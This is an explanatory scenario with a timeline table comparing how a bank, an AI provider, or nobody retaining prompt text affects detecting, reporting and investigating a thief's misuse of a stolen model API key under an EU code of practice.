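Suppose the bank is in the EU and a thief starts using its key on Monday, March 1, 2027. The model helps him write malware, and on March 9 he uses it to copy a logistics company's customer database. His software sends the results back to the model, so the prompts also contain evidence that the theft succeeded. If anyone stores the text, monitoring software detects the pattern on March 11. The bank has no alarm on its metadata, and its next cloud bill arrives on April 5.

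| Date | Provider keeps the text for 30 days | Bank keeps the text for 90 days | Nobody keeps the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Provider stores the thief's first prompts | Bank's storage receives the first prompts | Provider deletes the first prompts after answering |
| March 11 | Provider's reviewer reads the flagged prompts and warns the bank | Bank receives an alert; provider receives one without the text | Nobody receives an alert about the pattern |
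| March 12 | Bank cancels the key and asks the provider to preserve the text | Bank cancels the key, suspends deletion and starts reading | Thief keeps working |
| March 15 | Bank and provider match request identifiers to separate the thief's requests from the bank's own | Bank tells the provider and the logistics company what it found | Thief keeps working |
| March 16 | Provider's report is due under the EU code | Provider's report is due if the alert started the clock | Provider has nothing to report |
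| March 20 | Provider has already reported | Provider's report is due if the bank's explanation started the clock | Provider has nothing to report |
| March 31 | First prompts would have expired without the request to preserve them | Bank still has the full text | Thief keeps working |
| April 5 | Investigators still have the full text | Bank still has the full text | Bill reveals the theft, and the bank cancels the key |

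On Amazon Bedrock, AWS rather than the provider would store and review the text. The dates under the EU code apply only if the provider has signed the code and the theft counts as a serious incident.

When the provider holds the text, it can warn the logistics company on March 11, as soon as its reviewer sees the company's name. When the bank holds the text, the warning depends on how quickly the bank's staff read the alert and decide what they may share. March 11 is a Thursday, so if nobody read the alert until Monday, the provider might have to file its first report on Tuesday with little more than a category and a severity.

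If nobody keeps the text, the thief has the key for five weeks. His requests came from an unfamiliar address, so an alarm on the bank's metadata could have cut those five weeks to a day, but it couldn't have recovered his prompts. At best, the provider might have classifier results showing that several requests scored high for malware.

The logistics company might discover its own loss, but it would have no obvious reason to connect the loss with the bank. If the thief was careless, the same network address could appear in both companies' logs, but someone would have to compare them to notice. In its report, the bank could tell its supervisor how long the thief had the key and how much text he exchanged with the model, but not what he used the model for.
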